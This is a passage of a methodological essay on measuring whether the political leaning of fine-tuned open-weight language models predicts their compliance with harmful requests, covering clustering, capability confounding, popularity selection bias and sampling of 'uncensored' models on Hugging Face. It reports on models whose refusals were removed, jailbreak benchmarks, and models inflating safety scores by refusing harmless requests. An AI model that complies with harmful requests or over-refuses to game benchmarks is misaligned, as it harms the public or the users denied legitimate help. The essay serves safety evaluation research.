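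For 400 models in 100 lineages of four, with intraclass correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, the effective sample size was 211. If ten authors each made 40 of these models, and $\tau_x$ and $\tau_y$ are 0.3 and 0.4, it falls to about 61. Testing models from many bases is therefore less useful if the same few people modified all of them.

*Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) develops standard errors for groups that overlap in this way. The analyst computes the variance of the estimate three times, grouping the models by lineage, by author, and by each combination of lineage and author. The analyst then adds the first two variances and subtracts the third, since the first two both include it.

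Clustering by everything available is not always right, however. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice should depend on how units entered the sample and how they received the treatment. For example, they estimate the effect of college on earnings from census data covering every US state. Clustering by state gives a standard error of 0.0269, while their method, which accounts for differences in college attendance within each state, gives 0.0035.

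If an author removes refusals from every model they publish, the author determines which models get the recipe, so an analyst estimating its effect should cluster standard errors by author. The usual clustering by lineage may give standard errors that are much too large if most lineages contain models both with and without the recipe and the sample includes nearly all the lineages of interest.

### When ideology and recipe coincide

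Adjusting for the recipe means comparing models that were made with the same recipe but differ in ideology. If everyone who made a right-leaning model also removed its refusals, and nobody who made a left-leaning model did, then no right-leaning and left-leaning models share a recipe, and this comparison can't be made. It requires models of both leanings for each recipe, a condition statisticians call positivity, or overlap. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* warns that without it the data can't support causal conclusions even when there is no confounding bias.

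A regression may still produce a coefficient by using differences in how far right the right-leaning models are and assuming that the same straight line holds across the whole scale. The estimate also becomes imprecise. If ideology and recipe correlate at $r_{xR}$, adjusting for the recipe multiplies the variance of $b$ by $1/(1-r_{xR}^2)$, for a given amount of unexplained variation in compliance. At a correlation of 0.9, 400 independent models give the same precision as 76 would if ideology and recipe were uncorrelated. At 0.99, they give the precision of 8.

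*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes combinations that happen to be absent from combinations that cannot exist. A list might lack left-leaning models with refusals removed only because nobody has uploaded one, in which case a researcher could make some under controlled conditions. The problem is harder if the recipe is a single partisan dataset that teaches the ideology and also contains an answer to every request. Every model made with that recipe is then exposed to the ideology, so a researcher would have to separate the dataset's political content from its lack of refusals before testing which of them changes compliance.

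With existing models, the analyst can keep only the recipes that people have used for both left-leaning and right-leaning models. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that restricting a sample this way changes the question, because the answer then applies only to the remaining cases. If the only shared recipe is fine-tuning for role-play, for example, the estimate describes role-play models and may not hold for models with their refusals removed.

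## Safety tests of weakened models: size and capability

Fine-tuning can also change a model's capability, meaning its general competence on standard benchmarks. Training on a narrow task may make a model worse at other tasks, and a model that writes poorly can get misleading scores on both a political quiz and a test of harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much lost capability can distort scores on harmful requests.

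### Four small models and five training sets

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the conversational versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B separately on each of five harmless datasets. The number before the B is the number of weights in billions. Alpaca contains general instructions, GSM8k school mathematics problems, and Science10k science questions with worked reasoning. ARC has multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers, and BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage. They used four settings of the training method and tested the models after each of five passes through the data, which gave 400 versions.

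The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from BeaverTails-Intent and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, classified the replies. The table gives the percentage it flagged as harmful for the version of each model that did best on its training task.

| Model | Before training | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
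|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harmless training did not reliably make the models less safe. Qwen3-4B, for example, became much safer after mathematics training. But the two Qwen models trained on ARC, a set of school science questions, seem to have become dangerous as a result.

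Models trained on ARC and BoolQ learned to answer in a single letter or word, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply such as "C" contains no harmful information. Across the versions of Qwen3-4B, the harmfulness rate rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model and a rough sign of incoherence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity whenever researchers report safety scores for fine-tuned models.

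### Refusing, failing and helping

Even coherent replies can get conflicting scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also scored replies from the Alpaca-trained models with SORRY-Bench's judge, which decides whether a reply carries out the request. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since a model can answer a risky question in a safe way. The two scores agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall. Ideology could therefore correlate positively with one score and negatively with the other on the same replies.

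The choice of requests mattered too. After training on GSM8k, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench and more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent.

A model that gives no harmful help may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates replies that decline because a request is harmful from replies that cite a lack of ability. One reply can do both, and a reply that doesn't refuse does not prove that the model was willing to help.

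Benchmarks treat failed attempts differently. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and scores how much of each task they complete. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that operate computers, leaves failed runs out of its main safety rate. A judge that looks only for refusals counts a failed attempt as compliance.

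Suppose that two invented models each refuse 40 of 100 harmful requests. The weaker one fails at 30 and gives usable help with 30, while the stronger one fails at 5 and gives usable help with 55. Their compliance scores depend on the rule:

| Treatment of failed attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Leave out | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Count as compliance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

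If a model refuses a share $f$ of requests and succeeds at a share $s$ of those it attempts, it gives usable help on a share $(1-f)s$ of all requests. This share is the better measure of how much harm the model could do. The refusal rate $f$ is better for testing whether ideology changes a model's willingness to comply, because it does not depend on how well the model performs the task.

### Weak models on a political quiz

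A model that misreads harmful requests will probably misread political statements as well. *Navigating the digital spectrum* includes a check for this, the share of each model's Political Compass answers that point toward the libertarian left, where most models lean. Random answers would give 50 percent. On the economic items, Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 50 percent, while the 27B version scored 71 percent. Among Qwen3 models, the share rose from 55 percent at 4B to 67 percent at 32B.

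Gemma 3 1B scored near the center of the compass even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79 percent of the economic items, because those answers canceled out. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) found something similar with a different set of policy statements. The two smallest models it tested gave no statistically reliable answer to many of them.

However, *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and found that larger models were no more consistent across prompts than smaller ones, except in the DeepSeek family. The link between capability and an ideology score may depend on the test.

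Where capability is linked to ideology score, the link can create a correlation between the score and harmful compliance that isn't evidence about the effect of politics. A weak model that answers at random, like one that answers "neutral" to most items, will score further right than the left-leaning majority. If the safety test counts failed attempts as safe, the weak model will also look harmless, which lowers the correlation between right-leaning scores and compliance. If the judge flags incoherent replies as harmful, the same model will look dangerous, which raises the correlation.

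### Do safety scores follow capability?

The practice of correlating safety benchmarks with a general capability score goes back to *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). The title is their term for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 conversational models on twelve capability benchmarks and used each model's position on the first principal component, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, as its capability score. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the safety benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer.

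About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. But for three jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43.

The jailbreak tests come closest to measuring harmful compliance, so these figures suggest that more capable models complied somewhat more. The evidence is weak because even with 26 independent models, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.2, and some models in the sample were related.

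Later results differ. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 when they expanded the sample to 41. Within individual companies' models, the correlation was positive in some cases and negative in others, and averaged 0.26. Wang and colleagues used different jailbreak prompts from Ren and colleagues and measured capability with only two knowledge tests, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an analyst has to estimate how capability relates to compliance in the models at hand rather than assume a direction.

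Correlations from small samples can be misleading. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

Researchers have also questioned whether safety is a single property that could rise or fall with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variance between models, while three explained 77 percent. The factor they named refusal strictness covers HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose scores correlated at 0.89. Models that did well on these two tended to do badly on a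 test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A model can therefore improve its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, fell under a different factor, together with a health benchmark. Only these two of the eight benchmarks scored replies by searching for set phrases, so the grouping may partly reflect the scoring method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this explanation. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept, and safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly. A correlation between ideology and compliance on AdvBench may therefore not hold on HarmBench, and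 capability may affect scores on the two differently.

### Partial correlation

If capability affects both scores, the usual remedy is a partial correlation. The analyst predicts ideology from capability with a straight line, does the same for compliance, and correlates what the two predictions leave unexplained. Write $r_{xy}$ for the correlation between ideology and compliance, and $r_{xc}$ and $r_{yc}$ for their correlations with capability. The partial correlation is

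$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Suppose that ideology and compliance correlate at 0.4, and that their correlations with capability are 0.6 and 0.5. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Subtracting this from 0.4 and dividing by $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.75}$, or 0.69, gives a partial correlation of about 0.14. This would be nearly three standard errors from zero with 400 independent models, but could easily arise by chance with an effective sample size of 25, as in the earlier example of eight lineages.

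Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version of this method. After they adjusted for capability, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure harmful compliance, so they should agree, and the result shows that adjusting for capability need not remove a real relation.

### Cause, consequence or scoring error

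The formula gives the same result whatever role capability plays, but the result is not always useful. If base models that are more capable before fine-tuning lean further left and also give more usable harmful help, starting capability is a confounder, and the analyst should adjust for it. Subtracting lineage averages already makes this adjustment, because all fine-tunes of one base model start with the same capability.

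The capability of the finished model is harder to handle because fine-tuning can change it. Suppose that heavy training on partisan text makes a model less capable, and that less capable models fail at more of the harmful tasks. Capability is then a mediator, like birthweight in the smoking example, and adjusting for it hides part of the training's effect on compliance. Researchers should not adjust for it if they want to know whether partisan models are more harmful in practice. They might adjust to find out whether these models are more willing to help, but counting refusals directly would be simpler.

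Adjusting for capability can even create a correlation. Suppose partisan training and refusal removal both lower capability but are otherwise unrelated, and right-leaning scores are unrelated to compliance. Among equally weak models, those with little partisan training are more likely to have lost capability through refusal removal, so they tend to comply more. If right-leaning scores and compliance correlate with capability at −0.6 and −0.5, and with each other at zero, their partial correlation is −0.43. The analyst would conclude that right-leaning models are safer than others of the same capability, even though the adjustment alone produced the pattern.

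Low capability may also affect the scores without affecting the traits they are supposed to measure, as with the one-letter replies. A linear adjustment works poorly here because the problem starts abruptly, when a model stops writing sentences. The training that made Qwen3-4B's replies to harmful requests meaningless also raised its accuracy on ARC from 78 to 87 percent. A capability score based on multiple-choice questions could therefore rate this model as improved, and adjusting for that score would not remove the error.

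It is better to deal with such errors before computing any correlation. A tester can exclude replies that do not address the request and models whose political answers are no more consistent than chance, and report how many of each were excluded. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety requests in the format of the fine-tuning task. For example, a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions by letter would choose among harmful and harmless options.

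### Imperfect measures of capability

The number of parameters, or weights, in a community fine-tune is nearly always known, but it is only a partial substitute for benchmark scores, which many fine-tunes lack. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how well size predicts the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. Size explained between 12 and 52 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the task. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that do better on one task therefore still tend to do better on others.

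Size is even less useful within a lineage, because nearly all fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter base have 8 billion parameters, however much the fine-tuning damaged them.

A capability score from benchmarks has the opposite weakness, because it may largely reflect model size. In Kearns's standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance, and size predicted 47 percent of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some error. Two main factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41 and 36 percent. Rescaling the scores without adding size to the model produced nearly the same split, so the rescaling probably accounts for it. Either way, a single capability score may leave out the ability that matters for compliance, such as following long instructions.

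A noisy measure of capability leaves some of the confounding behind. Let $\kappa$ be the reliability of the measure, and let $r_{xc}$ and $r_{yc}$ now be the correlations with true capability. If the rest of the measure is unrelated to both scores, the adjusted correlation is

$$\frac{r_{xy}-\kappa\,r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-\kappa r_{xc}^2)(1-\kappa r_{yc}^2)}}$$

If capability fully explains the correlation between ideology and compliance, and correlates at 0.6 with one and 0.5 with the other, then ideology and compliance correlate at 0.3. Adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would reduce that correlation to zero. A measure with $\kappa = 0.7$ would leave 0.11, and one with $\kappa = 0.47$, the figure for size and Kearns's dominant factor, would leave 0.19, more than half of the spurious correlation. Across 400 independent models, 0.19 would be over three standard errors from zero.

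Error in the capability measure can also make the adjusted correlation too small, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may have happened in their study. It can happen when capability pushes ideology and compliance scores in opposite directions. Capability then hides part of a positive relation between the scores, and adjusting for a noisy measure of capability recovers only some of the hidden part. Averaging several benchmarks would reduce the noise, and at least one of them should require the model to write full answers.

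## Surveys of uncensored models: selection by popularity

The way testers select models can make a correlation misleading, even if an analyst measures both scores accurately, records every lineage and recipe, and adjusts for capability. Nobody can test every model on a hub with millions of them, so testers tend to choose models they have heard of. If ideology and compliance both help make a model well known, the correlation among well-known models will differ from the correlation across the whole hub.

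### Twenty models out of 8,608

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models with terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions. By September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (each holding a model's files and its page) from 1,303 accounts. Testing them all would have taken too much computing power, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 harmful requests.

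The selection rule started with modified models that people can run on their own computers. Within each family of base models, a script ranked the candidates by number of parameters, with extra weight for releases from the previous six months, and kept the top one. It then took the 20 highest-ranked of these. The rule did not use popularity. The final list does not follow the rule strictly, since ten of the 20 models have "Qwen" in their names, including two versions of the same Qwen2.5-32B.

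On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Sokhansanj's preprint from a month earlier gives 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and some later accounts repeat those figures. The preprint used a less accurate judge model, which classified compliance correctly in 89.0 percent of 300 replies that Sokhansanj labeled by hand. GPT-5, the judge in the published article, was correct on 99.7 percent of them. The journal published a two-page correction by Sokhansanj in January 2026, and anyone reusing the article's figures should check them against it.

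The gap between modified and unmodified models is so large that a different choice of models would hardly have closed it. The average for modified models depends more on which ones were tested. Llama derivatives make up 57 percent of the repositories in the article's table of major families, but only three of the 20 tested models have "Llama" in their names. In the preprint's results, those three complied with 46 percent of requests on average and the other 17 with 79 percent. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the catalogue lowers the overall average from 74 to about 60 percent. That estimate depends heavily on three models, but it shows how much the mix of families affects the average.

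Sokhansanj also concludes that compliance does not depend on size. In the preprint's table, size and compliance correlate at −0.40 across the 20 modified models (1.8 standard errors from zero). Without the two largest models, both Llama derivatives, the correlation is −0.02, so the base model may explain the pattern better than size does. The conclusion is reasonable for models of 14 to 42 billion parameters. But the selection rule favored large models, and none of the 20 has fewer than 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the catalogue is 8.1 billion.

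Some of the 50 requests are political, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, so the compliance score may partly measure ideology. The same may be true of the UGI Leaderboard's willingness score.

### Accounts and copies

A few accounts receive most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts had 60.6 percent of tracked downloads, the top ten had 76.8 percent and the top 20 had 85.8 percent. The article's abstract attributes the 60 percent to the top 5 percent of accounts, which is evidently a slip for the top five. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, which must have at least 85.8 percent of downloads because they include the top 20. 10a Labs repeats the "top 5%" and also reports that these accounts made 60 percent of the uncensored models, though the figure is a share of downloads. For models, the article reports that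 the top 20 accounts host 54 percent of the repositories.

The account that hosts a model may not have made it. 10a Labs separated 3,471 original uncensored models from 8,164 compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61 percent of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The largest of these, mradermacher, is also the largest account in Sokhansanj's catalogue, which did not separate copies from originals. If originals were as common there as in 10a Labs' data (28 percent), its 8,608 repositories would contain about 2,400 distinct uncensored models.

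Counting copies as separate models can distort a correlation as well as inflate the number of models. The account huihui-ai made 192 of the originals, or 5.5 percent, and other accounts copied them about 1,800 times. Counting every repository once would raise huihui-ai's share to 17 percent and triple the influence of any peculiarity in its recipe. The standard error would also be too small. The usual formula gives 0.009 for 11,635 repositories, but if copies behave like their originals, the true standard error is at least 0.017, even if all the originals are independent.

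### How selection creates a correlation

A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Selecting a sample by a collider can make those two variables correlate in the sample even when they are unrelated in the full population.

Suppose that people download some models for their right-wing politics and others because they refuse nothing. A popular model that often refuses must then be popular for another reason, quite possibly its politics, while a popular model with no particular politics probably refuses little. Among popular models, right-leaning scores would therefore go with lower compliance, even if ideology and compliance were unrelated across the whole hub.

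The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let ideology $X$ and compliance $Y$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let popularity be their sum, $P = X + Y$. Write $D = X - Y$ for their difference. $P$ and $D$ are independent and each has a variance of 2. Keeping only the most popular 10 percent of models reduces the variance of $P$ to 0.169 of its original value, or 0.338, and leaves the variance of $D$ at 2. In the selected sample,

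$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)-\mathrm{Var}(D)}{4}=\frac{0.338-2}{4}\approx-0.415$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)+\mathrm{Var}(D)}{4}=\frac{0.338+2}{4}\approx 0.585$$

and the correlation is −0.415/0.585, or about −0.71.

Real popularity also depends on many other things, such as a model's size, its author's reputation and its release date. Let $a$ and $b$ be the correlations of popularity with ideology and with compliance, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores before selection. If all three variables are normally distributed, the correlation after selection is

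$$r_{\text{selected}}=\frac{r-k\,ab}{\sqrt{(1-k a^2)(1-k b^2)}}$$

where $k$ is the share of popularity's variance that selection removes. This is the earlier formula for adjusting for a noisy measure of capability, with $k$ in place of the measure's reliability. Keeping the top 10 percent removes 83 percent of the variance, so it has the same effect on the correlation as adjusting for a measure of popularity with a reliability of 0.83.

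The table gives the correlation after selection when the two scores are unrelated on the hub.

| Popularity's correlation with ideology and compliance | Top 50% kept | Top 10% kept | Top 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.71 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The first row is an extreme case in which nothing else affects popularity. With correlations of 0.3, the bias is small enough to ignore in most samples. Selection can also create a positive correlation, as in the last row. If higher ideology scores mean further right, and people prefer models that lean left and comply, right-leaning models will appear to comply more.

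Selection can also hide a real correlation. If the two scores correlate at 0.3 across all models on the hub and each correlates at 0.5 with popularity, their correlation among the most popular 10 percent is only 0.12.

Some evidence suggests that popularity depends on compliance, or at least on a reputation for it. According to 10a Labs, Triangle104, the second-largest maker of copies, chose models whose names or descriptions contained uncensoring keywords. Copying makes a model easier to find and run. Neither survey measured ideology, so $a$ is unknown. An analyst could estimate both correlations by scoring a random sample of models and comparing the scores with their downloads.

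### Narrowing the range

Selecting by compliance alone has a simpler effect. A catalogue of models labeled "uncensored" omits most of the models that refuse often, so compliance varies less in it than on the hub. If selection reduces the standard deviation of compliance to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r_{\text{selected}}=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

provided that ideology changes with compliance along a straight line and scatters equally around it everywhere. This is called range restriction.

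In Sokhansanj's published results, compliance has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across all 25 models but only 11.4 points across the 20 modified ones. A correlation of 0.5 in the full group would therefore shrink to about 0.24 among the modified models. With 20 models, the standard error is 0.22, so a researcher would probably conclude there was no relation.

Selection by ideology alone shrinks the correlation in the same way, but it doesn't change the slope of a straight-line regression of compliance on ideology. If moving one point to the right raises compliance by 0.05 across the whole scale, it also does so among right-leaning models alone. An analyst with a sample of openly partisan models should therefore report the slope along with the correlation, although both are biased if the models were selected by compliance.

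### Models and uses

A correlation across models gives a fine-tune with ten downloads the same weight as one with ten million. Equal weighting is appropriate for questions about what fine-tuners make. For questions about what users are exposed to, it may be better to weight each model by its downloads, which can give a very different answer. For example, repositories labeled as quantized made up 47.5 percent of those in Sokhansanj's analysis of file formats but only 10.1 percent of the downloads, although many labels were missing.

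Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each. The ten most downloaded models account for 47 percent of all downloads. Seven of those ten are original releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, not models modified to remove refusals. They count as uncensored because they had little or no safety training. Results weighted by downloads would therefore largely reflect a few base models, and community fine-tunes would have little influence.

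Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. If model $i$ has weight $w_i$, the effective sample size for independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With Lin and colleagues' download figures, this is at most 34 for all 11,598 models.

Weighting by downloads does not undo selection by popularity either. Suppose a hub has 1,000 models for each of four combinations of ideology and compliance, so the two are unrelated, and a tester is more likely to include popular models.

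| Kind of model | On the hub | Chance of inclusion | In the sample | Average downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, complies | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Right-leaning, refuses | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Left-leaning, complies | 1,000 | 0.20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Left-leaning, refuses | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 2,000 |

The correlation in the sample is −0.31. Weighting by downloads changes it only to −0.30, because this gives more weight to the models that the tester was already more likely to pick.

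Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, notes that download counts include automated requests from software. One person may download a model many times, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Some people also get models from places other than Hugging Face. Of the 1,643 applications using uncensored models that 10a Labs found, 43 percent mentioned Ollama, a separate program and registry for running models, and only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers can't observe what a model does once it is on someone's computer, as a report on these models by the public radio station WYSU (2026) explains.

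*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) found that the most downloaded models tend to be small and are not always the most liked. Two testers who each take the "top 100" could therefore get quite different samples if one ranks by downloads and the other by likes.

### Sampling from a full list

The most reliable remedy is to choose models at random from a complete list. The tester decides what belongs on the list, such as all original fine-tunes published before a certain date, and then gives each model a known chance of selection. If every model has the same chance, selection by popularity cannot create a correlation.

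Obscure models are worth testing because they are not all inferior versions of popular ones. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) evaluated more than 2,000 models and found little-used ones that outperformed the popular choices. The best descendant of Llama-3.1-8B had orders of magnitude fewer downloads than the official conversational version.

A simple random sample will contain few popular models. In Lin and colleagues' data, only 7.9 percent have more than 10,000 downloads, so a sample of 400 would include about 32 of them. A tester who also wants to study popular models can stratify, which means dividing the list into groups and sampling each separately. Taking 200 models with more than 10,000 downloads and 200 from the rest would give a decent estimate for each group. To describe the whole list, the tester then weights each sampled model by the number of models on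 the list it represents, which is 4.6 for each popular model and 53 for each of the others. This design gives more information about popular models but reduces the effective sample size for the whole list from 400 to about 234.

Lin and colleagues stratified their sample by how the models were made, drawing 12 at random for each of four methods (training on uncensored data, abliteration, merging and compression). They also tested the models these came from. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of 55 harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23 percent for the censored ones. This is lower than Sokhansanj's 80 percent, but the studies differed in their requests and scoring as well as their sampling, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much the choice of models mattered.

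### Inverse-probability weighting

An analyst can try to correct an existing sample by weighting each model by $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the model's chance of having entered the sample. In the example with four kinds of models, each left-leaning model that refuses gets a weight of 50 and each right-leaning model that complies gets 3.3. Every kind then counts as 1,000 models again, and the correlation returns to zero. For the exposure question, the analyst would multiply this weight by the model's downloads.

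The correction depends on three assumptions. Every model in the target population must have had some chance of inclusion, because weighting cannot account for models that could never appear in the sample. The analyst must also know each model's chance of inclusion or estimate it correctly. Among models with the same estimated chance, inclusion must be unrelated to the scores.

A tester who drew the sample knows each model's exact chance of being included. An analyst using someone else's leaderboard has to estimate those chances, usually with a regression that predicts which of the hub's models appear on it from their downloads, likes, size, date, author and lineage. This works if those variables explain why models were included, but it fails if users request models because they tried them and liked how they answered, which the hub's metadata doesn't record.

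Very small chances of selection make the estimate unstable even when the assumptions hold. In the example, the 20 left-leaning models that refuse carry a quarter of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 253 out of 720. If the tester had drawn 10 or 30 of these models instead of 20, the estimate would have moved noticeably. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

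### Models missing from the list

A random sample can represent only the models on the list it is drawn from. A list built by keyword search leaves out models whose names and descriptions do not show that they are uncensored. The name Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, for example, does not indicate that its makers trained it on data with the refusals removed. When Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models they had already labeled, its average recall was 74 percent. Keyword searches also return unrelated models. 10a Labs discarded 30 percent of its 17,727 search results as false positives, though it used a language model to sort them and did not check the sorting by hand.

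For most purposes, a model and its copies in other file formats should count as one model. The tester can keep the original and drop the copies after testing a few pairs of originals and copies to confirm that compression has not changed either score. If the original has disappeared, the tester can use a copy instead. An analyst measuring exposure should add the copies' downloads to the original's.

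Deleted models are harder to handle because a hub may delete them for reasons related to the scores. Suppose the example hub's moderators remove half of the right-leaning models that comply and leave everything else. The correlation falls from zero to −0.17, and even a perfect random sample of the remaining models would reproduce that correlation. Deletions can be large. Triangle104's whole account, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. A tester can limit the problem by saving the list of models and their files on a fixed date, or by comparing an old list with the current one to see which models are gone.

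No list includes the models that people train but never upload. If someone trains five versions and publishes only the one that kept the original political leaning and still answers every request, they have selected on both ideology and compliance. Weighting can't correct for this because the four discarded versions could never be sampled, so a correlation across models on the hub describes only what people chose to publish. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves and testing every version.

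## Fine-tunes of one base: within-lineage comparison

Suppose a tester scores twelve models from three lineages. The lineages have average ideology scores of −4, 0 and 4 and average harmful compliance of 20, 40 and 60 percent. Each lineage has four models. Their ideology scores are 1 point above or below the lineage's average, and their compliance is 5 percentage points above or below it, with one model for each combination. In the first lineage, two models have an ideology score of −5 and two have a score of −3. In each pair, one model complies with 15 percent of harmful requests and the other with 25 percent.

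The correlation between ideology score and compliance is exactly zero within each of these lineages, but 0.91 across all twelve models. A fine-tuner who moved a model in the first lineage from an ideology score of −5 to −3 would therefore have no reason to expect its compliance to change.

### Splitting the pooled correlation

The covariance of two scores is the covariance of the lineage averages plus the covariance of the models' departures from those averages. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

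$$r = r_B\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1-\rho_x)(1-\rho_y)}$$

Here $r_B$ is the between-lineage correlation, with each lineage weighted by its number of models, $r_W$ is the within-lineage correlation, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the intraclass correlations in the sample. In the example, the ideology scores have a variance of 10.67 between lineages and 1 within them, so $\rho_x$ is 0.91, and $\rho_y$ happens to be the same. The lineage averages lie on a straight line, so $r_B$ is 1. The first term is therefore 0.91 and the second is zero.

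When most of the variance lies between lineages, the within-lineage correlation hardly affects the pooled one. Suppose the tester had found only two models in each lineage, and the one further right complied less than the other. The within-lineage correlation would be −1, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.83.

Pooling lineages can also hide a correlation within them. If the intraclass correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, a within-lineage correlation of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.41 between lineage averages produce a pooled correlation of about zero. A pooled correlation near zero is therefore not evidence that ideology scores and harmful compliance are unrelated among fine-tunes of the same base.

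Subtracting the lineage averages can make the estimate much more precise. In the earlier example of 400 models in eight lineages, the pooled correlation had a standard error of about 0.20 because models in the same lineage resembled one another. If the base model accounts for all of that resemblance, the within-lineage correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. This smaller error applies to the average relation in those eight lineages, and the relation could differ in another lineage.

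Subtraction removes real differences between lineages but leaves the random error in each model's scores, so error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. If an ideology score has a reliability of 0.8 and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, its reliability within lineages is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. The reliability of the eleven-question willingness test, which has an intraclass correlation of 0.5, drops from 0.73 to 0.46. A true within-lineage correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.24. Comparing models within a lineage therefore requires longer tests than comparing models from different companies.

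### A trend within groups of training data

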